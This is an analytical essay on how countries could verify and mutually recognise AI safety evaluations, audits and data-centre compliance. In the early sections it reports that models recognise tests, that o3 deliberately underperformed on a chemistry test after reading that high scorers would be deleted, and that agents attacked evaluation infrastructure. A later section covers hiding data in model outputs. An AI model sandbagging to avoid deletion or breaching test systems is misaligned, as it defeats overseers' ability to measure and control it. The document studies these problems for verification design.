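A result is repeatable if another laboratory gets the same result by following the same protocol, and valid if it measures what the law addresses. C wants to know whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. A multiple-choice biology test could give identical scores in every country and still reveal little about that, because answering exam questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results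 informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Models can also recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy institute, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found that frontier models can reliably tell records of tests from records of real use. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. But if it suspected a test in almost every case, evaluators would struggle to find out how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

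*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also examined whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use.

Some evidence suggests that models act on what they infer about a test. IAPS describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A note in the material stated that OpenAI would delete models with high scores. o3 worked out all the right answers in its reasoning, then gave answers that earned a failing score. If the test had been checking for dangerous chemistry knowledge, o3 would have passed because of its low score.

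A common protocol offers no protection against this, and may make it worse. If every laboratory uses the same prompts and simulated office, each gives the model the same hints that it is being tested. A and C would then agree on a false result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The network's guidance recommends that evaluators report any signs of awareness that a model puts into words, but notes that a model may be aware without showing it. Apollo Research (2026) expects concealment to become harder to detect as models become more capable. Laboratories could partly guard against shared errors by each adding some of their own tests, but their scores would then be harder to compare.

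Shared tests also become less reliable over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was once one of the standard measures of programming ability. OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A laboratory could have repeated the test perfectly and still obtained a score that was no longer a good measure of programming ability. If a law had named SWE-bench Verified as its agreed test, either legislators would have had to amend the law or regulators would have had to keep enforcing an unreliable measure.

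The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST opened a programme that tests models on data their developers never see (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). The American institute in the network, since renamed CAISSI, also wrote a new 600-question chemistry test with the company Scale AI. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company held back the data because models become fitted to tests that circulate widely (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

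Keeping test questions secret conflicts with the idea of a standard that anyone can check. If only an American agency knows the questions, C's regulator has to trust that agency's judgment of what counts as dangerous. Running the test inside protected hardware can keep the questions from the developer, but C would still have to trust the people who wrote them. For ordinary subjects, an agency could publish a hash of its questions before the test and the questions themselves once it retires them, so that others could check its work. Publishing questions about weapons would be reckless, even after they were retired. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material.

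A and C could instead write separate secret tests to the same specification. One test would almost certainly be harder than the other, so both laboratories would first have to try their questions on several of the same models and adjust the threshold to account for the difference. Allied countries could manage this, since they would have to share scores but not questions.

A capable agent may attack the test. UK AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had set up wrongly, so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI did reach evaluation infrastructure, and California later sued the company over the incident. If an agent can alter the settings or read the answer key, the score may be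 worthless even if the log is intact and the signature is genuine. The protocol therefore has to cover the security of the laboratory's machines, and someone has to read the records of what the model did as well as the final score.

### How much the auditor can see

Many of these problems are easier to detect with more access. A laboratory that can only send questions to the public product has little chance of finding out whether the developer trained the model on the test or runs a more dangerous version internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information.

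| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word; a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
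| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is the treaty-grade level, because a government relying on an audit of a rival's laboratory would have to assume that the laboratory might be lying. AAL-1 is enough only if C already has some reason to trust the developer. Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides its computing power among projects, and the minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

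A single audit is not enough, even with deep access, because companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that its conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the product automatically in between. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they changed. C's regulator would need notice of the lapse as well as the original certificate.

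Deeper audits are also likely to be less repeatable. Two laboratories can run the same 500 questions, but two teams of auditors who interview staff and read internal messages may well form different opinions of the same company. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results already vary more as evaluators move from testing a model to a whole system or a group of agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible where they can, but also to be free to choose their methods and follow up on what they find. For C, a narrow, repeatable test and a broad audit based on judgment are useful for different purposes, and a demanding law would probably require both.

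In September 2026, executives of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump unveiled after meeting industry leaders. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and NPR reports that the document indicates there will be no government regulation for now.

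The reference to safety practices is close to what Brundage and colleagues want, because it covers the company as well as the model. But the work of an "auditor or evaluator" can range from a few weeks of questioning a public chatbot to a long examination of training records. A company could keep the promise with an AAL-1 audit, which the leading developers could have obtained before they signed. NPR found that evaluators still have no uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and face possible conflicts of interest.

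C could make the promise more useful by setting a minimum level in its own law, for example by admitting a frontier model only with a current AAL-2 report. The developer might then send C a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, but a company in A may be unwilling to share it with a foreign regulator.

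## How do countries come to accept one another's checks?

C's regulator may be able to confirm that the laboratory in A ran the agreed test well, signed its report and entered it in a log, yet still have no legal reason to act on the result. Governments faced the same problem with electrical goods, toys and medicines long before AI. They solved it with a chain of institutions that turns a test done abroad into a certificate accepted at home.

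### From a test report to a legal duty

For the running example, the chain would have five links:

1. **A standard** says what to test and how.
2. **A testing body**, here the laboratory in A, applies the standard. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratories, describes what a competent one needs, such as trained staff and records that let others trace a result.
3. **An accreditation body** examines the laboratory and confirms that it is competent to run particular tests. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, while in the United States several private ones compete.
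4. **Foreign accreditors** examine A's accreditor. Under arrangements long run by two international associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, accreditors review each other's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own.
5. **A law or treaty** obliges C's regulator to accept reports from laboratories with this kind of accreditation.

The first four links can exist without the fifth, because the accreditors' arrangements bind accreditors and not governments. Accreditation also covers only particular kinds of testing, so a laboratory accredited to test toys for lead is not accredited to test a model for biological weapons knowledge. An accreditor for that work would need assessors who could tell whether a laboratory had tried hard enough to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, and few people have that expertise.

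Some schemes go further and forbid a second test. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the International Electrotechnical Commission has its testing bodies review each other and bars countries from repeating the tests. This stops governments from using extra tests to delay imports. It would be a poor rule for AI at present, because the joint exercises between government institutes found scoring errors only by running the same test twice.

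### Accepting a result or accepting a rule

C could accept A's test results while keeping its own rule, or it could accept A's rule in place of its own. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats these separately. Members must accept the results of other members' checks whenever possible, if they are satisfied that those checks offer equivalent assurance. They need only give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent.

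Countries can accept one another's test results while keeping their own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an American laboratory can test a radio against European requirements, which saves the manufacturer a second test. Countries can also accept products that meet one another's rules, as they do in the EU's internal market. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for having less alcohol than German law required, since France allowed its sale.

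For AI, the first kind would mean that the laboratory in A ran C's test and applied C's limit, which might allow dangerous help on up to 12% of tasks. Under the second kind, A might set a different test with a limit of 15%, and C would admit any model that passed it. Accepting A's rule saves the developer more work, but it lets A's legislature decide how much risk people in C bear.

Countries can avoid that choice by writing the same standard into their laws. If A and C adopted the same test and limit, they would need to recognise only each other's results. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call such intentional overlap between rules "regulatory interoperability". They observe that companies are now unsure which rules to follow and even which firms to hire to check their compliance.

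Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the checks. The EU accepted Swiss certificates for medical devices until 26 May 2021, when new European rules took effect. During a wider dispute over relations with Switzerland, the EU declined to update the part of their agreement that covered these devices. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and relabel their products, although the devices were as safe as before.

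### Which links exist for AI?

The most complete chain of standards, certification and accreditation for AI covers how companies organise themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to handle its AI. A companion standard sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it, and accreditors can assess those bodies. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but a company with an excellent process can still release a dangerous model. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

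The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, Article 40 gives its system a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards, and Autischer and colleagues report that delays have pushed the work into 2026.

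In the meantime, a company can use an assessment to improve its own system, as the researchers did in an experiment. They rebuilt a system that reads emotions from faces, originally made for an interactive film, and assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first assessment showed that the test data contained too little information about race and age to judge fairness. They replaced the data, improved the model, and met the criteria in the two areas they examined, out of six. However, no authority has to take the result into account.

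Under *Article 39*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a body established outside the EU may do the work of a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU country has approved to assess products. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page on *Article 39* pairs the article with recital 127, which ties it to the EU's trade commitments and favours recognising competent bodies' results wherever those bodies are based.

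Article 39 would help only some companies, because providers of most high-risk systems in the Act's list, including software for hiring and credit decisions, assess themselves and need no notified body. Makers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, both European and foreign.

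Article 39 would not help the developer in the running example, because the Act has no notified bodies for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that these models have no harmonised standard yet either. Their developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code does not bring the presumption that Article 40 gives. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the Union. If C were the EU, its AI Office could find the report from A's laboratory persuasive, but no rule would oblige the office to accept it.

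### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has one of the oldest and most developed systems of recognition. Trager and colleagues cite China's aviation law, which accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them at least match the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. New aircraft designs get a further check. The manufacturer's home country examines the whole design, and importing countries then validate the resulting certificate by studying selected points and relying on the first regulator for the rest.

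The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate within weeks. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. By the second crash, 59 airlines worldwide were flying the model.

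The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful but did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment. A review panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, so its staff could not easily see what the whole system would do. Because foreign regulators relied on the FAA and the FAA relied on Boeing, Boeing's mistake carried over into the approvals of dozens of countries.

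Within days of the second crash, other regulators stopped relying on the FAA's checks. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and review the flight controls beyond MCAS. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020, but EASA waited another ten weeks. EASA also set its own conditions, such as letting pilots switch off a false stall warning that had distracted the crews, and got Boeing to commit to developing an additional source of the sensor data.

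EASA kept its agreement with the FAA, and repeating every American examination would have been wasteful. It could take back part of the work because it had engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing needed European customers enough to give it the data. A regulator in country C that had relied on country A's laboratories for years might have neither the staff nor the bargaining power. It could still ban the AI model, just as China grounded the aircraft before anyone had established the cause. But it could not judge whether the developer's repair had worked.

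The closest parallel with AI is the delegation to the manufacturer, because developers know their models far better than any regulator does. Before recognising A's certificates, C would need to know how much of the work A's regulator had delegated to the developer. C would also need notice whenever the developer changed something the original assessment had covered.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

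Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions and leave national regulators to supervise companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the agreed minimum standards in its law and show that it can enforce them.

Under one version of those standards, each country would license three things:

- the development and release of models above a computing threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations
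- the companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects

The organisation would have no power to punish anyone. Certified countries would ban imports of products that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar import restriction and compares it to countries closing their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification.

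Under the proposal, a country could lose its own certificate if it failed to apply these trade restrictions. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to others. Here, governments would instead have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if one or two of the largest markets left, because exclusion from the remaining markets would be a much weaker threat.

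Certifying countries also protects developers' secrets. A's regulator would inspect the developer, and the international organisation would inspect only A's regulator, so foreign officials would have less chance to learn how the developer trains its models. Small countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. These are advantages over a network of protocols that bypasses states. Unlike a cryptographic proof, a national regulator can also enter a building, question employees and look for models that a company uses only internally.

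The evidence that such systems work is encouraging but inconclusive. Trager and colleagues note that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation also contributed, and nobody can say how much ICAO added. Their other example is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries combat money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

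The main weakness of certifying countries is that a country's certificate provides little information about a particular model. The United States would have passed almost any assessment of aviation regulators in 2017, yet its regulator missed a fatal fault in the 737 MAX, the product of a leading national company. Certification by country would also let a careless developer in a certified country export while blocking a careful one in an uncertified country, however good its proof of compliance.

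Import bans are also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airliner from an uncertified country is easy to recognise at an airport, but if a company uses a foreign model to write part of its software or design a component, the finished product may carry no trace of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models would be much easier to enforce.

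Such bans would also have to survive a challenge under trade law. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to survive if a tribunal accepts that they protect an important interest, contribute to that aim, and restrict trade no more than necessary. Internationally agreed standards would strengthen the case. A ban that excluded only a political rival would look more like disguised protectionism.

The most important governments may not want to join. The established nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree on inspections more easily. Trager and colleagues see no similar shared interest in AI, where a leading country may suspect that its rivals want to use the organisation to learn its companies' secrets. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, or starting with a smaller group of allies.

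Jurisdictional certification and technical proofs could make up for each other's weaknesses. Country C could rely on country A's certification for matters that need inspectors, such as internal models and the laboratory's honesty, and ask the developer for a technical proof that the model on sale is the one A's regulator examined. A failed proof would also give C some evidence about how reliable A's regulator is.

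### How much is there to recognise in 2026?

Countries can recognize one another's checks only if at least two of them have checks that carry legal weight, and few countries do. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty "middle powers", including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. These jurisdictions matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, so all of them are in C's position. Ten have no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. The other ten have 85 in total, 44 of them in the EU and Brazil.

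The gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is widest for testing. Sixteen of the jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six of those provisions are binding. Only two, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the developer of a model to have it tested. Under 90 of the 136 provisions, the company or agency responsible for the system may or must do the testing itself.

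The test in the running example, which measures how much a model adds to what a novice could do without it, appears only twice in the collection, in the EU's code of practice and in a UK document on evaluation methods. Most provisions that name a type of test don't say what counts as passing. Korea and the EU set numerical thresholds for their extra duties, but Korea's threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training computation, is ten times the EU's. Korea's extra duties also apply only if the model is state of the art and meets a test of severity.

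Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot make them change anything. If it found a model dangerous, another country could decide to rely on the finding, but the British government could not order the developer to withdraw the model on that basis.

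Counting binding provisions probably understates the pressure on companies in some countries. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and Japan requires tests from firms that want to sell AI to the government. But a foreign regulator cannot easily recognise an informal expectation. Schwab and colleagues argue that each country could close much of the gap on its own by attaching legal consequences to the findings of its existing testing bodies. This seems a more realistic first step than a new treaty.

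The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led survey, offers similar evidence. Of the 24 countries it assessed, two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 30% had them for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. One indicator covers all three, so the share for recognition alone could be higher.

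Recent international agreements mostly provide for cooperation without requiring countries to accept one another's checks. The UK and Canada agreed in 2024 that their AI safety institutes would share expertise and exchange staff. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call would not give a developer that passed a test in France the right to sell in Canada, though officials who have worked together on incidents may later find it easier to agree to recognize each other's tests.

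### Who writes the standards?

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires WTO members to base their technical rules on relevant international standards. A country that departs from such a standard may have to justify the departure, so whoever writes the standard gains influence over the laws of countries that had little part in writing it.

At ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish AI standards jointly, each participating country has one vote. A standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. The United States and China both take part, so these standards have a better chance than most of being acceptable to rivals. But experts from companies do much of the drafting, and a country that can send twenty engineers to the meetings will shape the text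 more than one that only votes at the end.

China is also building its own institutions. In July 2026, according to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI development. If the organization began to write technical standards, its members might adopt tests that differ from those of the mostly Western-aligned network of testing institutes, to which China does not belong. A developer would then face two international standards.

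The WTO's appeal judges held in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels that a standard counts as international only if it comes from a body whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. A closed group of Western institutes or one centered on China could not meet that condition. Their standards could still spread widely if large markets required them.

### Whose keys count?

When a country recognises digital evidence, its regulator needs a list of public keys whose signatures it will accept. The regulator can verify mathematically that the key of A's laboratory signed a report, but C's law determines whether that signature counts as a valid test. Similarly, a technically flawless electronic signature from a foreign provider gets the legal status of a European "qualified" signature only if the EU has recognised that country's providers.

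C could list every foreign laboratory's key itself, which would give it close control but require constant updates. Alternatively, C could list the key of A's accreditation body, which would sign the keys of the laboratories it approves. The second method mirrors the paper chain and is much easier to run, but it would let A's accreditor admit a new laboratory to C's system without asking C. C should therefore accept keys the accreditor signs only for named tests and for a limited time.

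Electronic passports already work roughly this way. Each country uses its own top-level signing key to certify the keys that sign its passports. Countries exchange the public halves of their top-level keys directly or through a directory that ICAO runs, and no world authority holds a master key. A border officer can confirm which country issued a passport, but the officer's own country still decides whether to let the traveller in.

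Hardware attestation adds a signer that no government appointed. The processor in B signs with a key that its manufacturer certified, so C must add the manufacturer to its list. Existing agreements suggest that governments are cautious about relying on each other's security evaluations. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, but generally only at the lower levels of scrutiny. Recognition of the most demanding evaluations, such as those of chips in bank cards, is mostly limited to a smaller European group. Chips used for attestation of dangerous AI models would need these more demanding evaluations.

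Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that countries acting together could set up shared certification authorities that none could build alone. A and C might jointly run the authority that approves manufacturers' keys, each with a veto over additions. That would help against a dishonest company, but Ansari rates none of the paper's twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and a shared authority does not change who physically controls the machines.

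C also needs a rule for removing keys. It could remove a small laboratory's key in an afternoon, and customers' software would reject that laboratory's reports from then on. But removing a dominant chip maker's key would cut off most AI services in the country, including those from developers who had done nothing wrong. Unless C had already approved a second manufacturer, it would probably have to keep accepting signatures it no longer trusted while companies replaced their machines.

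## How could rival states check each other's data centres?

Mutual recognition suits countries that broadly trust each other's institutions. Suppose instead that B, where the developer's model runs, and C are both major AI powers and suspect each other of preparing for war. Each has promised not to put a frontier model into wide use until it passes the agreed test. C can still use a signed report and a cryptographic proof to confirm that the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested. But C worries most about the models that B does not sell. B's government now has to prove compliance, and it could order companies, laboratories and chip makers on its territory to help it cheat.

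### Four claims to check

The framework of Baker and colleagues adapts one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It starts with declarations. Anyone in B who owns or uses a large cluster of AI chips would have to declare the chips and what they ran, including the models, data and code. Computers would examine these secrets under conditions that let almost nothing out. C could be confident that B was complying if four claims were true:

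1. The declared work is what B says it is. For example, a declared model really came from the declared data and code.
2. The declared work obeys the rules, so the model passed its test before wide use.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. B has no large stock of hidden chips.

B needs only one weak check to get away with cheating. If C had a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three claims but only a 40% chance of finding hidden chips, B would hide chips, and C's chance of catching it would be 40%. Baker and colleagues also say that small violations of several kinds could add up to a large one, so each check needs a safety margin.

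The framework covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Below that scale, inspectors would have to examine ordinary companies' machines and measure much more precisely.

The third claim requires compute accounting, which means checking that declared activities explain all use of a known stock of AI chips. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which can fit on a memory stick.

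A small percentage error can leave room for a large undeclared training run. Suppose B declares 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If C can account for 95% of those hours, 10.8 million remain unexplained. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 in training, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The missing 5% would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

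### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a family of methods that could in principle check all four claims on its own, so using several layers provides backups.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The AI chips record and sign what they run | Poor security record; most hardware flaws are permanent |
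| Network taps | Separate devices record data that moves between chips | Full coverage needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power meters and similar instruments, plus trusted computers that repeat some of the declared work | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | A government can limit the secret to a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors who question staff | Some people lie well |
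| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

**Chip features** give the most direct view of the calculations of any layer. C's regulator needed attestation of a single model, but a treaty would need a record of everything the chips ran. One way to get that record is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job and prevent the chip's owner from deleting any. The chips could also block work that breaks the rules.

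Researchers have often broken security features of this kind. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and roots of trust. If a hardware flaw forced countries to replace four million AI chips at $30,000 each, it would cost them $120 billion.

**Network taps** could record a random sample of the intermediate results that thousands of chips constantly exchange during a large training job. Analysts' software could then check whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. Because the taps are separate from the AI chips, engineers can design them purely for security and add some versions to existing data centres. Both countries would use the same simple, published design and take some of the devices apart to look for hidden functions.

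However, some of the fastest links are inside the same package as the chips, and their makers keep the designs secret. Taps further out capture less of the traffic. Taps are also of little use on encrypted traffic unless B shares the key, which could weaken B's security.

Sensors can measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, which give a rough idea of how much work the chips did but cannot confirm which model they were training. Recomputation can confirm this. B saves snapshots of its model during training, and a trusted computer starts from one snapshot, repeats the declared steps and checks whether it arrives at the next. The computer can also check the model's answers to users by running the same questions again.

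C then adds up the work the declared jobs should have needed and compares the total with the sensor readings. Hidden work should show up as declared jobs that take too long or chips that use more power than expected.

Neither country would trust a computer that the other controlled, so Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters of computers that both sides secure. The country doing the checking would supply, guard and operate the machines, so that it could trust the results. The country being checked would control the building, watch every cable and search everyone who left, so that only an agreed amount of information, such as a pass or fail, could get out.

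These clusters can be small because C needs to recompute only a sample. As with sampled proofs, if 1% of the segments in B's log are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including a false one, almost regardless of the log's length. If 100,000 chips produce 100,000 equal segments in three months, repeating 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original computing time. About 300 similar chips could do that in another three months.

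If recomputation exposed a false segment only half the time, C would need to recompute twice as many segments. B must also commit to its whole log before C chooses the sample. Otherwise, B could prepare only the segments that C asks for. Sampling finds false entries but not missing ones, so C also needs the sensors.

The other three layers rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting most of the people who build data centres and supply parts. Inspectors could regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence a whistleblower. They could also offer rewards for reports of violations.

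These methods could start soon because they need no new technology. They would also strengthen the technical layers, since tampering with chips or taps takes people who might talk. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government that used a few carefully watched loyalists, and they will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### What researchers have built so far

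Both rivals would have vetted the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, but rivals can't easily trust the same chip, because its maker could have hidden something in it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey from the same year which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They therefore designed a gateway with no processor that both sides must trust. It builds on the idea of a "digital perimeter" around a cluster, from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

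The gateway sits where data enters and leaves B's cluster:

1. It overwrites the parts of each message's technical header that the sender could otherwise choose freely. The replacement values come from a coin-flip protocol, in which B's device and C's device each commit to a random number, reveal it and combine the two. Neither side can control the result.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little hidden information.
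3. C's processor hashes the content of the messages and sends only the hashes to C.
4. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any computing, gives B a copy of everything that goes to C. B can confirm that only hashes leave, and similar splitters let C confirm that B has not altered them.
5. Later, C picks some of the hashes at random. B must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers check it against the declared work.

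The gateway makes it harder to take the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It helps only if the results have no other route out of the building, so someone still has to inspect the site.

No one has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean message headers at that speed, so further engineering can probably close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

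The AI's own answers are the larger problem. Because rounding can change a model's words, the checker has to allow small deviations, and B could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that B could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

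That estimate comes from a test by Rinberg and colleagues on Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model. Their checker uses the same random seed as the original run, so it can recompute which word the model should have chosen and flag choices that rounding is unlikely to explain. It reduced the amount of information that could be hidden by a factor of more than 200, while wrongly flagging about one honest case in 10,000.

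Another approach is to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that many AI services already give identical results, down to the last bit, if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for its V4 model that gives identical results even when that number varies, apparently with little loss of speed. If B had to use such software and log its settings, C could treat any difference as a sign of false reporting. B's companies might accept this requirement more readily now that a leading developer uses such software for its own reasons.

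Chip features have also had a practical trial. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on protected hardware. All the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how well the hardware would resist a hostile government.

Sensor research has the same limitation. Ansari cites software that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. As of April 2026, no published study had measured how often detection from power use raises false alarms.

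*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) covers measuring individual chips. It cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips drew while training models, processing users' requests and doing other work. In some recordings, training was hidden within periods declared as ordinary service, which is much closer to what a treaty inspector would face.

Most of this technology is years from use in a treaty. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and cites an estimate that built-in chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

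Inspectors could carry out some checks much sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any.

States could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers but not the huge data exchanges of a large training run. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need to enter the building, which rivals are especially reluctant to allow.

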